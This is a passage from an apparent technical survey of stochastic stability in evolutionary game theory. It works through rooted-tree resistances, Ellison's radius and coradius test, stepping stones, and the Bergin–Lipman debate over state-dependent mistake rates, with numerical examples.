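| Play B | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Play C | 0 | 5 | 8 |

All three actions give conventions. B is stochastically stable and C is not, even though C is payoff-dominant and would also be risk-dominant in a two-action game with either of the others. Against an even mixture of B and C, for example, C's expected payoff is 6.5 and B's is 6.

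The resistances again follow from the share of mistakes in a sample that makes a new action the best reply:

| Change | Mistaken action | Condition | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | B | 5(1 − p) + 7p ≥ 6(1 − p) | 1/8 |
| B to C | C | 5(1 − p) + 8p ≥ 7(1 − p) + 5p | 2/5 |
| C to B | A | 5 ≥ 8(1 − p) | 3/8 |
| B to A | A | 6p ≥ 7(1 − p) + 5p | 7/8 |
| C to A | A | 6p ≥ 5 | 5/6 |

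C is never a best reply when it makes up less than 2/5 of a sample, so every play of C before that point is a mistake. Going from A to C therefore takes mistakes equal to at least 2/5 of the sample size. This bound is enough to rank all nine trees.

| Root | Tree | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| B | A→B, C→B | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| B | A→C, C→B | at least 0.775 |
| B | C→A, A→B | 0.958 |
| C | A→B, B→C | 21/40 = 0.525 |
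| C | A→C, B→C | at least 0.8 |
| C | B→A, A→C | at least 1.275 |
| A | B→C, C→A | 37/30 = 1.233 |
| A | C→B, B→A | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| A | B→A, C→A | 1.708 |

B has the least stochastic potential, 0.5 against 0.525 for C and 1.233 for A.

The explanation is that moving from C to B takes fewer mistakes if players mistakenly play A rather than B. Mistaken plays of B must make up 3/5 of the sample before B becomes the best reply, but mistaken plays of A need to make up only 3/8. C has a payoff of 0 against A, while B has a payoff of 5 against both A and C. With enough A in the sample, B is therefore the best reply even if nobody in the sample has played it. Mistakes towards A don't help players move from B to C, because they make C less attractive.

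If A were removed from the game, leaving C would take 3/5 and leaving B would still take 2/5, so C would be selected. With A present, B is selected instead, although the population almost never settles on A when mistakes are rare. Young notes that risk dominance and stochastic stability also disagree in an example from his 1993 paper, which again has nonzero payoffs for failing to coordinate. In another of his examples, players who fail to coordinate do get zero, and a convention that gives both sides 6 is selected over a risk-dominant one that gives one side 4 and the other 10. The risk-dominant one would be selected if those two were the only options.

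But B's advantage over C is small. The actual number of mistakes is the share times the sample size k, rounded up. With a sample of 40, the best B-tree needs 5 + 15 = 20 mistakes and the best C-tree needs 5 + 16 = 21, so the time spent at C relative to B shrinks only in proportion to ε. With a sample of 10, rounding makes both totals 6, and B and C are both stochastically stable. For every sample size of 36 or more, only B is stochastically stable.

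Mistakes may also come in batches, as when several people react to the same news. Young argues that this divides every resistance by the batch size and so leaves the ranking unchanged, provided that batches are small compared with the number of mistakes needed. In this example they would have to be quite small. With a sample of 40 and batches of five, B is still selected, because its tree needs four batches and its rival's needs five. With batches of ten, the two conventions tie because both trees need three.

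The result depends even more on treating all mistakes as equally likely. When everyone else plays C, a player loses 8 by mistakenly choosing A but only 3 by choosing B. Under the logit rule, where a mistake's resistance is the payoff it loses, the shortcut through A no longer lowers the total resistance. Per unit of sample size, the resistance to leaving C is then 3/5 × 3 = 9/5 and the resistance to leaving B is 2/5 × 2 = 4/5, so C is selected.

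### What the method costs

The number of rooted trees on n points is n^(n−1). That is 9 for three conventions, 64 for four and a billion for ten. Fortunately, nobody has to list them. Every tree includes one arrow out of each point except its root, so its resistance can be no lower than the sum of the cheapest exits from the other points. A tree that attains this sum must be the cheapest for its root. In the game above, the cheapest exits cost 1/8 from A, 2/5 from B and 3/8 from C. B wins because its tree leaves out the most expensive of the three. (The radius test, from Ellison's *Basins of Attraction* (2000), also selects B.)

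Young uses this kind of argument for games with any number of conventions in which both sides always get the same payoff and miscoordination gives them zero. From any other convention, the exit that needs the fewest mistakes leads to the convention with the highest payoff, and those mistakes fill at most half the sample. Leaving the highest-payoff convention requires mistakes in at least half the sample. The tree in which every arrow points directly to that convention therefore has the least resistance, and the players end up with the best outcome available.

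A recent proof in *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) does the same for a three-player example with seven recurrent classes, and therefore 117,649 rooted trees. Exits from four of the classes each have a resistance of at least c, and the easiest exits from the other three have resistances of 0.1b, 0.9b and 0.9b. One tree, rooted at one of the four, has a total resistance of 3c + 1.9b. A tree rooted at any of the other three classes must include exits from all four, so its resistance is at least 4c, which is more than 3c + 1.9b. For the remaining roots, a tree with a resistance as low as 3c + 1.9b would have to contain a loop, which no tree can. The proof therefore takes only a few lines and doesn't examine the other trees one by one.

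Comparing the easiest exits from each convention also shows which payoffs have no effect on selection. In one of Young's examples, four conventions give row and column players payoffs of (23, 13), (23, 12), (40, 1) and (1, 20). The first is as good as the second for row players and better for column players, yet both are stochastically stable. The easiest way out of either is for row players to switch to the third convention, where they get 40 instead of 23. The column players' extra unit makes the first convention harder to leave by other routes, but no tree with the fewest mistakes uses those routes.

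Finding the weights is usually harder than finding the tree. Sandholm explains that the analysis has to account for how hard it is to move between every pair of equilibria. Ten conventions have 90 such transitions, and each weight is the smallest number of mistakes on any path through the full set of states. In the game with A, B and C, a record of 24 plays can take 9²⁴ forms, or about 8 × 10²². The five inequalities above replace a search through these records only because each change needs just one kind of mistake.

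The limiting distribution can be computed directly when records are very short. *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning* (2012) does this for adaptive play in a game where players choose between two keyboards, with records and samples of up to four plays. The risk-dominant convention was the only stochastically stable state whenever players sampled at least two plays. Young had proved this for large samples covering at most half the record, so in this game the result holds well beyond his conditions.

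### When the selected set is a cycle

The tree theorem ranks all recurrent classes, including those that are not conventions. For example, when the record and the sample both contain a single play, each player in a two-action coordination game does whatever the last opponent did. If the last pair chose different actions, the next pair swaps them, and the swapping continues until someone makes a mistake. One mistake can move the process from this cycle to either convention, or from either convention back to the cycle. The cycle and the two conventions therefore each have a stochastic potential of 2, so all three are stochastically stable.

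Longer records and partial sampling would eliminate the cycle here, but in games that are not weakly acyclic, a cycle can survive partial sampling and even be the only outcome selected. Suppose there are three actions. If both players choose from the first two, the row player wins by matching and the column player wins by not matching. The winner gets 4 and the loser 2. If both choose the third action, each gets 1, and all other combinations give both players 0. The only strict equilibrium is for both to choose the third action. But mistakes in 1/5 of a sample are enough to draw players out of it, because a winning action yields 4. Once they are cycling through the first two actions, they can expect about 3 even when the sample is evenly split between those actions, so it takes mistakes in 3/4 of a sample to bring them back. If memory is long enough, the population spends nearly all its time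 in the cycle. It is better off there, since the two players' payoffs total 6 in each play instead of 2.

The first two actions in this example form a minimal curb set, which contains every best reply to any belief about play within it and contains no smaller set with the same property. A strict equilibrium is a curb set with one action for each player. Bokrantz describes a variant of adaptive play by the economist Sjaak Hurkens that always ends in a minimal curb set, even in games that are not weakly acyclic. Players in this variant sample with replacement, so they may count the same play several times.

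This change removes much of the selection, because a player can draw the same mistake k times and fill an entire sample with it. In the game with A, B and C, a single mistake is enough to move between any two conventions, so every tree requires two mistakes in total and all three conventions are stochastically stable. The selection of B over C, and even over A, depends on each player having k separate observations.

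When a cycle is selected, the tree method gives the share of time spent in the cycle as a whole, but the process without mistakes determines how that time divides among the actions. *Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic* argues that a finite record is badly suited to studying this division when play hovers around a mixed equilibrium, because what happens next depends heavily on the order of past plays. Two records with the same frequencies can lead to different play if different plays are about to drop out. The paper instead proposes keeping every past play and reducing the probability of sampling it by a constant factor with each later play.

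## Radius and coradius: a shorter test that also gives waiting times

The tree method ranks all recurrent classes at once, so it needs the resistance between every pair. Checking a single candidate can take much less work. *Basins of Attraction, Long Run Equilibria, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (Ellison, 1996) introduced two measures for this, the radius and the coradius. The radius measures how hard it is for a population to leave a convention, and the coradius measures how hard it is to get there from elsewhere. If leaving is harder than arriving, the population must spend most of its time at that convention. The same two measures can also be used to work out how long it takes to arrive.

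### Two numbers for one candidate

Let Ω be a recurrent class, or several of them taken together. Its basin of attraction D(Ω) contains every state from which the process without mistakes is certain to end up in Ω. Write c(path) for the total resistance of a path. Norman (2006), in *Rapid Evolution under Inertia*, restates the definitions from the version that Ellison published in 2000:

R(Ω) = the smallest c(path) among all paths from Ω to a state outside D(Ω),

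CR(Ω) = the largest value, over all states x outside Ω, of the smallest c(path) among all paths from x to Ω.

So the radius R is the cost of the cheapest way out, and the coradius CR is the cost of the cheapest way in from the worst starting point. Ellison's theorem is that if R(Ω) > CR(Ω), then

1. every stochastically stable state is in Ω, and
2. from any state outside Ω, the expected wait to reach Ω is at most of order ε^(−CR(Ω)).

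For the ten students, the convention on the better computer has a radius of 7 and a coradius of 4. Because the radius is larger, the theorem implies that this convention is the stochastically stable one and that the wait to reach it is of order ε⁻⁴. This agrees with the wait of about 1/(210ε⁴) periods from the binomial formula.

The radius and coradius depend only on the resistances between recurrent classes. Once the population is outside D(Ω), it can reach some other recurrent class without further mistakes, so R(Ω) is the smallest weight of any arrow leading out of Ω. From a transient state, the population can always drift into a recurrent class without mistakes, so the worst starting point for the coradius is a recurrent class. With ten conventions, testing one of them involves nine arrows out and nine arrows in, instead of all 90. Their weights need not be calculated exactly, because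 it is enough to show that R is above some number and CR is below it.

### Why the test works

The bound on the waiting time is easier to prove than the selection result. From every state there is a path to Ω with a resistance of at most CR(Ω). Let T be the number of steps in the longest of these paths, taking one for each state. Wherever the population starts, its chance of reaching Ω within T periods is at least κε^CR, for some constant κ > 0. If it fails, it has at least the same chance in the next T periods, so its expected wait is at most T/(κε^CR) periods. This bound doesn't require R to be larger than CR, which is needed only for the selection result.

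To prove selection, take any recurrent class L outside Ω and its cheapest L-tree, whose arrows all lead to L. Two changes turn it into a cheaper tree with its root in Ω:

1. Add an arrow from L to the class ω in Ω that is cheapest to reach from L. This costs at most CR(Ω). The arrows now form a loop that runs from ω to L and back to ω.
2. Somewhere on its way from ω to L, the loop must leave Ω. Remove the arrow where it does so, which leads from some class ω′ in Ω to a class outside. This saves at least R(Ω).

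The loop is now broken, and ω′ is the only class without an outgoing arrow, so the result is an ω′-tree. Its resistance is at least R(Ω) − CR(Ω) lower than the L-tree's. L therefore does not have the least stochastic potential, and by the tree theorem it is not stochastically stable. The argument is very general because the tree theorem requires little more than irreducibility, as *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) points out.

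Ellison's original proof counts visits to states instead of comparing trees, and Norman (2003) follows it closely in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. Let y be a state in a recurrent class outside Ω. In the long run, the time spent at y relative to Ω is the expected number of visits to y before the population next reaches Ω, divided by the expected number of visits to Ω before it next reaches y. The numerator cannot exceed the expected wait to reach Ω, which is at most of order ε^(−CR). The denominator is at least of order ε^(−R), because each visit to Ω leads to an escape with probability at most of order ε^R. The ratio is therefore at most of order ε^(R − CR), so when R > CR, the difference also gives a minimum rate at which the competing conventions disappear as mistakes become rarer.

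### The three-action game again

In the game with actions A, B and C, players leave B once mistaken plays of C make up 2/5 of a sample, and no other exit takes fewer mistakes. They reach B from A after mistakes in 1/8 of a sample, and from C after mistakes in 3/8. Measured as shares of the sample, R(B) = 2/5 and CR(B) = 3/8. Since 2/5 is larger, only B is stochastically stable. This test uses three resistances instead of nine trees and doesn't need the awkward resistance from A directly to C.

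With a sample of 40, the radius is 16 mistakes and the coradius is 15, so the wait to reach B is at most of order ε⁻¹⁵. With a sample of 10, where B and C tie, both numbers round up to 4, so the test is inconclusive.

The candidate can also be a cycle, as in one of the applications in Ellison's paper. In the preceding section, a cycle through two actions was selected over the only strict equilibrium. That cycle has R = 3/4 and CR = 1/5, so it passes the test easily.

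### Stepping stones

A waiting time estimated from the coradius can be much too long. Suppose there are three conventions, X, Y and Z, and the path between X and Z that requires the fewest mistakes goes through Y.

| Change | Resistance |
|---|---|
| X to Y | 2 |
| Y to X | 2 |
| Y to Z | 2 |
| Z to Y | 3 |

Z has a radius of 3 and a coradius of 4, the total resistance of the path from X, so it fails the test. Z is still stochastically stable because its minimum-resistance tree has a resistance of 4, while those for X and Y both have a resistance of 5.

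The bound of ε⁻⁴ is what the population would face if it had to make all four mistakes together. But it can stop at Y for as long as it likes. Say that each change in the table has a probability of exactly ε raised to its resistance, with ε = 0.01. From X, the population waits 10,000 periods on average to reach Y. There it waits about 5,000 periods for something to happen, and half the time it moves on to Z. The other half of the time it falls back to X and has to start again. Write t_X and t_Y for the average waits to reach Z:

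t_X = 1/ε² + t_Y

t_Y = 1/(2ε²) + t_X/2

The solution is t_X = 3/ε², or 30,000 periods. A single jump with a probability of ε⁴ would take 100 million.

Ellison's modified coradius takes these stops into account. If a path passes through the recurrent classes L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ, where Lᵣ is the first one in Ω, its modified cost is

c\*(path) = c(path) − [R(L₂) + … + R(Lᵣ₋₁)].

CR\*(Ω) is defined like CR(Ω), with c\* in place of c. The theorem still holds if CR\* replaces CR in both the condition and the waiting time. For Z, the path from X has c\* = 4 − R(Y) = 4 − 2 = 2. The path from Y also has c\* = 2, with nothing subtracted because it has no intermediate stop. So CR\*(Z) = 2, and Z passes the test because its radius is 3. The bound on the wait falls from order ε⁻⁴ to order ε⁻².

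We subtract the radius R of an intermediate class because the population has a chance of taking the next step in every period it stays there, and a stay lasts about ε^(−R) periods. If the next step has resistance c, the probability that it comes before any other exit is therefore of order ε^(c − R), not ε^c. When no other exit has lower resistance, as at Y, c equals R and this probability does not shrink as mistakes become rarer.

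To adapt the tree proof, we replace the single arrow from L to Ω with arrows along the whole path, from L to L₂, from L₂ to L₃ and so on, and remove the arrows that previously left the intermediate classes. Each removed arrow had a weight of at least the radius of its class, so these changes add at most CR\*(Ω) to the tree's total weight. The rest of the proof is the same.

How much a stepping stone helps depends on how many mistakes it takes to leave it. If falling back from Y to X took only one mistake, R(Y) would be 1 and CR\*(Z) would be 3. The population would then need about 1/ε visits to Y before moving on, for a total wait of order ε⁻³. A stepping stone can also be too hard to leave. If leaving Y took five mistakes in either direction, the path from X would still have a modified cost of only 2, but the population would get stuck at Y. The modified coradius would be 5 because the maximum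 includes Y as a starting point.

Ellison's illustration, which Norman quotes, is a mouse that evolves into a bat. If a wing takes ten independent mutations and anything less than a full wing is fatal, all ten have to occur in the same animal. If every intermediate creature can survive, the mutations can occur one at a time. If each mutation has a one in a thousand chance per generation, the single jump would take 10³⁰ generations on average. Ten separate steps would take about 55,000, even if the lineage lost its latest mutation as often as it gained the next one.

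*Symbiosis emergence and abandonment in nature* (2025) applies the modified coradius to evolutionary history, using a coordination game about partnerships between species. The modified coradius gives tighter bounds than the plain coradius in this game because the symbiotic state is easier to reach through intermediate states than directly. According to the paper, this prediction fits the evolutionary record.

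### Reluctance can speed up change

Norman (2006) found that switching costs are a less obvious source of stepping stones. In his model, a player changes action only if the gain exceeds a switching cost δ. Under uniform mistakes, in a class of games that includes every pure coordination game, this cost never raises the order of the waiting time to reach the long-run equilibrium, and lowers it once δ is above a small threshold.

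For example, suppose a larger dormitory has 40 students and δ = 0.3. If a share x of the students use the better computer, its average payoff is 2x and the worse one's is 1 − x (ignoring, as Norman does, that students do not meet themselves). With ten users, the better computer's payoff is 0.5 and the worse one's is 0.75. The difference is less than δ, so nobody switches. The same is true of every state with 10 to 17 users. At 18 users, the better computer's payoff is 0.35 higher, which is more than δ, so everyone using the worse one switches.

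| | No switching cost | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on the way to the better convention | 14 | 18 |
| Of these, mistakes that must come together | 14 | 10 |
| Order of the wait | ε⁻¹⁴ | ε⁻¹⁰ |
| Radius of the better convention | 27 | 23 |

The route is longer in total, but the last eight mistakes can happen one at a time. Each of the eight resting states has a radius of 1, so CR\* = 18 − 8 = 10. Even a switching cost of 0.025 would save one mistake.

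People who find switching costly may also experiment less. Norman considers this and finds that the change is still faster as long as switching costs do not reduce the mistake rate too sharply. A wait of order ε⁻¹⁰ is still very long when ε is small. Ellison advised checking the maximum wait before relying on such a prediction. In his view, the stochastically stable set is a reasonable guide to the medium run if that wait is short, but should be treated with caution if it is long.

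### Actions that are best against half the population

An action is ½-dominant if it is the unique best reply whenever at least half of a player's opponents choose it, whatever the rest do. With two actions, this is the same as strict risk dominance. The radius test gives a short proof of Ellison's result that, in games with any number of actions, the convention on a ½-dominant action is the only stochastically stable state when players in a large population meet at random and mistakes are uniform.

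Expected payoffs change continuously with the shares of the population playing each action. An action that is strictly best when half the opponents play it is therefore still best at some share q slightly below one half. From any other state, mistakes by about qN of the N players are enough to make it everyone's best reply, so CR is at most about qN. The action remains the best reply until about (1 − q)N players have switched away from it by mistake, so R is about (1 − q)N. Since q is below one half, R exceeds CR once the population is large enough for rounding not to matter. The proof does not depend on what the other equilibria are or how many there are.

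Many games, including the one with A, B and C, have no ½-dominant action. B comes closest, but when half the opponents play B and half play C, B yields 6 and C yields 6.5. C is not ½-dominant either, because when half play C and half play A, C yields 4 and B yields 5.

Comparing actions only in pairs gives a weaker condition. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) reports Kandori and Rob's 1998 result that, under uniform mistakes, an equilibrium that risk-dominates each of the others in a pairwise comparison is stochastically stable if the game also has the marginal bandwagon property. A game has this property if each action's advantage over any rival is greatest against opponents who play that same action. In our example, C wins all its pairwise comparisons but B is still selected, which is possible only because the game violates the property. B's advantage over C is 2 against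 opponents who play B, but 5 against opponents who play A.

Attitudes to risk can also change which action is ½-dominant. Mohammadi and colleagues show that the radius test applies to risk-sensitive players in games with any number of actions, provided that best replies are calculated with their risk-adjusted value V. With a positive λ, each payoff π in effect becomes exp(λπ), and C is ½-dominant in the game with A, B and C when

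exp(8λ) + 1 > 2 exp(5λ),

which is true for λ above about 0.13. So a large population selects C instead of B if its members are even mildly risk-seeking.

### When the test gives no answer

Ellison described the method as "not universally powerful". The condition R > CR\* is sufficient for selection but not necessary. Consider three conventions U, V and W with these resistances:

| From | To U | To V | To W |
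|---|---|---|---|
| U | – | 3 | 5 |
| V | 1 | – | 3 |
| W | 4 | 4 | – |

The cheapest trees have resistances of 5 for U, 7 for V and 6 for W, so only U is stochastically stable. The radius test cannot establish this:

| Candidate set | Radius | Modified coradius | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 3 | 4 | No |
| U and V | 3 | 4 | No |
| U and W | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| W | 4 | 5 | No |

The test rules out V but leaves U and W undecided. U's radius is low because three mistakes take the population to V, even though it nearly always comes straight back. Adding V to the candidate set does not help, because three mistakes then take the population out of the set, from V to W. The radius counts this exit in full, although the time spent at V is only of order ε² relative to the time spent at U. Subtracting the radius of an intermediate class does not help either, because the path from W to U through V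 then comes to 4 + 1 − 1 = 4 mistakes, the same as the direct path.

W has the largest radius of the three conventions but is not selected, so how hard a convention is to leave does not by itself determine whether it is selected. *Positive feedback in coordination games* gives two conditions, either of which guarantees that the convention with the largest radius is stochastically stable under the logit rule. Every two-action coordination game satisfies both. Under the logit rule, the radius depends on how many mistakes it takes to leave the convention and how much payoff those mistakes lose.

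### Which convention comes next

Later work has filled the gap by following the population from one recurrent class to the next. Levine and Modica (2016), in *Dynamics in stochastic evolutionary models*, show that when mistakes are rare, the population next moves to a recurrent class that it can reach with the least resistance, after a wait of order ε^(−R). They use this result to build a recursive algorithm that gives the relative long-run shares of all the classes, not just which one is stochastically stable.

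The same reasoning settles the case of U, V and W. The population goes next from U to V and from V to U, so these two form a loop. The population leaves U at a rate of order ε³ and V at a rate of order ε, so it spends about ε² as much time at V as at U. The loop can then be treated as a single class. The population leaves it for W directly from U at a rate of order ε⁵, or from V at a rate of order ε² × ε³, which is also ε⁵. It returns from W at a rate of order ε⁴. The time spent at W is therefore of order ε compared with U, which matches the difference of 1 between their trees.

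In Levine and Modica's main example, five players choose between two actions. Two matched players each get 2 if both choose the first action, 1 if both choose the second, and 0 if they choose differently. Each period, one player reconsiders and, with probability ε, picks an action at random. Leaving the better convention takes three mistakes, and leaving the worse one takes two. At ε = 0.01, their transition probabilities imply that the better convention lasts about 3.4 million periods on average and the worse one about 17,000.

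During those 3.4 million periods, single players often defect from the better convention and come back. The population spends about 2.4 percent of its time with exactly one defector, nearly five times its total time in the worse convention, but each visit lasts only about five periods. Once the population leaves full agreement for the last time before the convention falls, it takes about 14 periods to cross to the worse convention, and this time hardly changes as ε becomes smaller. The crossing almost always involves the fewest possible mistakes, so the number of players on the better action drops from five to zero without going back up.

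They apply this to the fall of dominant states, using the end of the Qing dynasty in China as their example. They ask whether the eventual winners fight back and forth with the old power for a while before taking over. In the model they usually do not, because long struggles that nearly succeed are much less likely than a short run of bad luck. The model depends on transitions having very small probabilities, so this result describes the typical collapse of a very stable order, not every revolution.

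### Mistakes that are not equally likely

Ellison's theorem allows any resistances, not only counts of mistakes, but the paths are harder to find when some mistakes are more likely than others. With uniform mistakes, the most probable way out of a basin is generally a direct jump, in which just enough players make a mistake in the same period. Norman (2003) points out that this may not hold if the probability of a mistake depends on the state. A gradual route can then be more probable, for example if each mistake makes the next one more likely.

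His version of the theorem therefore uses the transition probabilities themselves. The most probable path has the largest product of probabilities. If each transition from i to j has the weight −log pᵢⱼ, this is the path with the smallest sum of weights. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding the shortest route through a network, finds this path in a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of states. An intermediate class counts as a stepping stone if going through it is more probable than going directly. Norman shows that the best path uses all such classes, so small steps remain faster than large jumps when mistakes are not uniform.

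For the logit rule, a path's waste is a more convenient measure than its number of mistakes. Waste is the total payoff that revising players give up along the path by not choosing a best reply. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, use it to characterize the stochastically stable states for any arrangement of who revises when, including several players at once. Radius and coradius are defined as before, with waste in place of the number of mistakes. *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (2015) applies this version to a game in which players choose among network links and gain from using the same one. When players revise independently, the test shows that only the best outcomes for the group as a whole are stochastically stable.

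## When mistakes depend on the state: the Bergin–Lipman result and the replies

In the game with actions A, B and C, the selected convention changed when players were less likely to make mistakes that lowered their payoffs more. Bergin and Lipman found that if mistake rates can vary freely from state to state, rare mistakes can select any convention.

### A better convention that players leave less readily

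Their example is a symmetric coordination game with these payoffs for the row player:

| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Play 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Play 2 | 4 | 6 |

The convention on action 1 is payoff-dominant. Action 2 is risk-dominant because it earns 5 on average against an even mixture of the two actions, while action 1 earns 4. Each period, all N players choose a best reply to what the others did in the previous period, except that a player who makes a mistake plays the other action.

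Action 2 has the higher payoff once more than 40 percent of a player's opponents choose it. With ten players, four mistakes upset convention 1 and seven upset convention 2. The counts are the same as in the example of the students and their computers, but here the better convention is easier to upset. With equal mistake rates, the ratio of time spent at convention 1 to time at convention 2 is therefore again about (4/7)ε³, so convention 2 is selected.

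Now let the mistake rate be ε^a in the basin of convention 1 and ε everywhere else. Write i\* for the smallest number of players on action 2 that takes the population out of that basin. Leaving convention 1 then has a probability of order ε^(a·i\*), and leaving convention 2 has a probability of order ε^(N − i\* + 1). Convention 1 wins if its exponent is larger, which means

a > (N − i\* + 1) / i\*.

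As the population grows, i\*/N approaches 2/5, so the threshold approaches (3/5)/(2/5) = 3/2.

| Players | Mistakes to leave convention 1 | Mistakes to leave convention 2 | Threshold for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 40 | 61 | 1.525 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 601 | 1.5025 |

With ten players, ε = 0.01 and a = 2, players near the better convention make one mistake in 10,000 choices instead of one in 100. The population then spends about 98 percent of its time at that convention, compared with less than a millionth under equal rates. The convention's basin is still the smaller of the two, but the mistakes needed to leave it are now rarer.

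Bergin and Lipman think such a difference is reasonable if mistakes represent experiments. In convention 1, everyone already earns the highest payoff in the game, so nobody has much reason to experiment. In convention 2, players might experiment in the hope of reaching the better outcome.

To change which convention is selected in the limit, however, the mistake rates must differ by more than a constant factor as ε goes to zero. Suppose players near convention 1 make a tenth as many mistakes as players elsewhere, however small ε is. The probability of leaving convention 1 falls by a factor of 10,000, but the exponents stay at 4 and 7, so convention 2 is still selected in the limit. At a fixed mistake rate, a constant factor can matter a great deal. The ten players would spend over 80 percent of their time in the basin of convention 1, the better convention, with ε = 0.1, but only about half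 a percent with ε = 0.01.

### Any division of time

At the threshold, the exponents are equal, so constant factors decide the outcome. With ten players and a mistake rate of bε^1.75 near convention 1, the ratio of time spent at convention 1 to time spent at convention 2 tends to 4/(7b⁴) as ε goes to zero. The two conventions get about equal time when b is 0.87, and convention 1 gets about 90 percent when b is 0.5.

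Bergin and Lipman's theorem extends this to any finite Markov process. Give each state i its own mistake rate εᵢ, and let the transition probabilities depend on these rates in any way that meets three conditions:

1. They vary continuously with the rates and equal those of P⁰, the process without mistakes, when all rates are zero.
2. The process is irreducible when all rates are positive.
3. The probabilities of moving out of state i depend only on εᵢ.

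Then for every stationary distribution of P⁰, some sequence of positive rates going to zero makes the long-run distribution approach it.

The reason is simple when there are two conventions. We can divide a small total η between their mistake rates, giving the first rη and the second (1 − r)η. The population spends nearly all its time at the first convention when r is close to 0, because it hardly ever leaves, and nearly all its time at the second when r is close to 1. The share of time spent at each convention changes continuously with r, so we can choose r to produce any division. Repeating this with ever smaller η gives the required sequence. For more than two recurrent classes, Bergin and Lipman replace the continuity step with a fixed-point argument.

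Adding small mistakes therefore does not by itself narrow the predictions. The selection results of 1993 depend on the restriction that all mistake rates go to zero at the same speed. But the theorem does not show that every pattern of rates is plausible, because Bergin and Lipman choose rates that produce the desired outcome without requiring that anyone would behave that way. They acknowledge that one might conclude that selection by mistakes is futile, but their aim was to encourage work on what mistakes are and why people make them.

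### What players have to lose

One candidate is a theory in which players choose how careful to be. In the model that van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, propose, players have a trembling hand and can steady it with effort. A player who accepts a mistake rate ε pays a control cost δv(ε), which rises without limit as ε approaches zero. If a mistake would lose l on average, the best rate satisfies

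−v′(ε) = l/δ,

so that the last bit of effort costs as much as it saves. For example, v(ε) = ε − ln ε gives ε = δ/(δ + l).

Suppose a player who slips in Bergin and Lipman's game picks either action with equal probability. In convention 1, the wrong action earns 4 instead of 8, so a slip loses 2 on average. In convention 2, the wrong action earns 0 instead of 6, so a slip loses 3 on average. With δ = 0.02, players slip 0.99 percent of the time in convention 1 and 0.66 percent in convention 2, so mistakes are now more common in the better convention.

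This holds in every symmetric two-action coordination game, because the risk-dominant convention is by definition the one where a lone deviation loses more. If mistakes that lose more are rarer, its basin is larger and deeper. Van Damme and Weibull confirm the 1993 result for the model of Kandori and colleagues without further assumptions.

Bergin and Lipman's experimenters respond to how much they are earning, which is 8 in convention 1 and 6 in convention 2. These careful players respond to how much they would lose from a mistake, which favors convention 2. Kolstad, in *Evolution with endogenous mutations*, argues that van Damme and Weibull's result depends on this focus on losses, and not on control costs as such. So van Damme and Weibull's reply covers mistake rates that vary with potential losses, but not those that vary with current earnings.

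For games with separate row and column roles, they have to show that all mistake rates go to zero at the same speed. In the example the rates do, since the ratio of δ/(δ + 2) to δ/(δ + 3) approaches 3/2 as δ shrinks. The unlimited cost of perfect control matters here because, if players could eliminate mistakes at a finite cost, mistake rates could fall exponentially with the loss, as they do under the logit rule, and would then differ in order.

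Even with unlimited costs, the result needs two regularity conditions. First, each player's mistake rates at different losses must be of the same order. For an example that violates this condition, take a game where convention A gives row players 5 and column players 1, convention B gives both 2, and miscoordination gives nothing. Equal mistake rates select A, because upsetting A takes mistakes in 1/3 of a sample and upsetting B takes only 2/7. But column players lose just 1 by deviating from A, while every other deviation from a convention loses at least 2. Suppose the first kind of mistake has probability y and the others at most y³. With a sample of k plays, column players can then upset A with a probability of order y^(5k/7), while upsetting B has a probability of at most order y^(6k/7), so B is selected instead. Van Damme and Weibull construct a control cost for which such a gap keeps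 reappearing as control costs shrink, so the long-run shares need not settle on any limit.

The second condition is that control costs are comparable across the two roles. Suppose row players get 2 and column players get 1 in the first convention, the payoffs are reversed in the second, and both get nothing if they fail to coordinate. If only column players make mistakes, those mistakes must make up 2/3 of a row player's sample to upset the first convention but only 1/3 to upset the second, so the process selects the convention that row players prefer.

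Players with more to lose may also gather more information before they choose. In *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions*, Ille lets both sample sizes and mistake rates depend on the potential loss. In a symmetric two-action game, the two have the same effect. For example, a sample 1.5 times as large near convention 1 would bring Bergin and Lipman's game to the same threshold as a = 1.5. In a game with two roles, a larger sample makes the player who draws it harder to persuade, whereas a lower mistake rate makes players in the other role harder to persuade, because they see fewer mistakes.

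Ille also doubts that mistakes become rare everywhere. Near the edge of a basin, the two actions have almost the same payoffs, so players have little reason to be careful. Ille finds that if the basins are of similar size, the population may stay near a mixture of both actions without forming a convention.

### Noise that treats both actions alike

A different approach is to ask which kinds of noise leave the selected convention unchanged, whatever their cause. In the model of Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, one player at a time reconsiders. If action 2 pays Δ more than action 1, the probabilities of choosing them satisfy

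ln(probability of 2 / probability of 1) = β g(Δ),

where g is zero at zero and never decreases. Noise vanishes as β grows. Under the logit rule, g(Δ) = Δ. Under uniform mistakes, g is in effect +1 when action 2 is better and −1 when action 1 is better.

Blume's condition is skew-symmetry, g(−x) = −g(x), which means that the chance of a mistake depends only on how much the two actions' payoffs differ, not on which action is better. He proves that all such noise selects the risk-dominant convention when the population is large.

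The proof multiplies the ratios between neighbouring states, as we did for the six hunters. In a large population, the convention on action 2 wins if the integral of g(Δ(p)) from p = 0 to p = 1 is positive, where p is the share playing action 2. In Bergin and Lipman's game, Δ(p) = 6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4, which rises from −4 to 6. The test therefore becomes

∫ g(x) dx > 0, taken from x = −4 to x = 6.

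With skew-symmetric noise, the part from −4 to 4 cancels out, leaving only the part from 4 to 6. Because g is positive there, convention 2 is selected.

Bergin and Lipman's unequal rates correspond to g = −a for negative x and g = 1 for positive x. The integral is then 6 − 4a, which changes sign at a = 3/2. The threshold is the same as before, even though players here revise one at a time instead of all at once.

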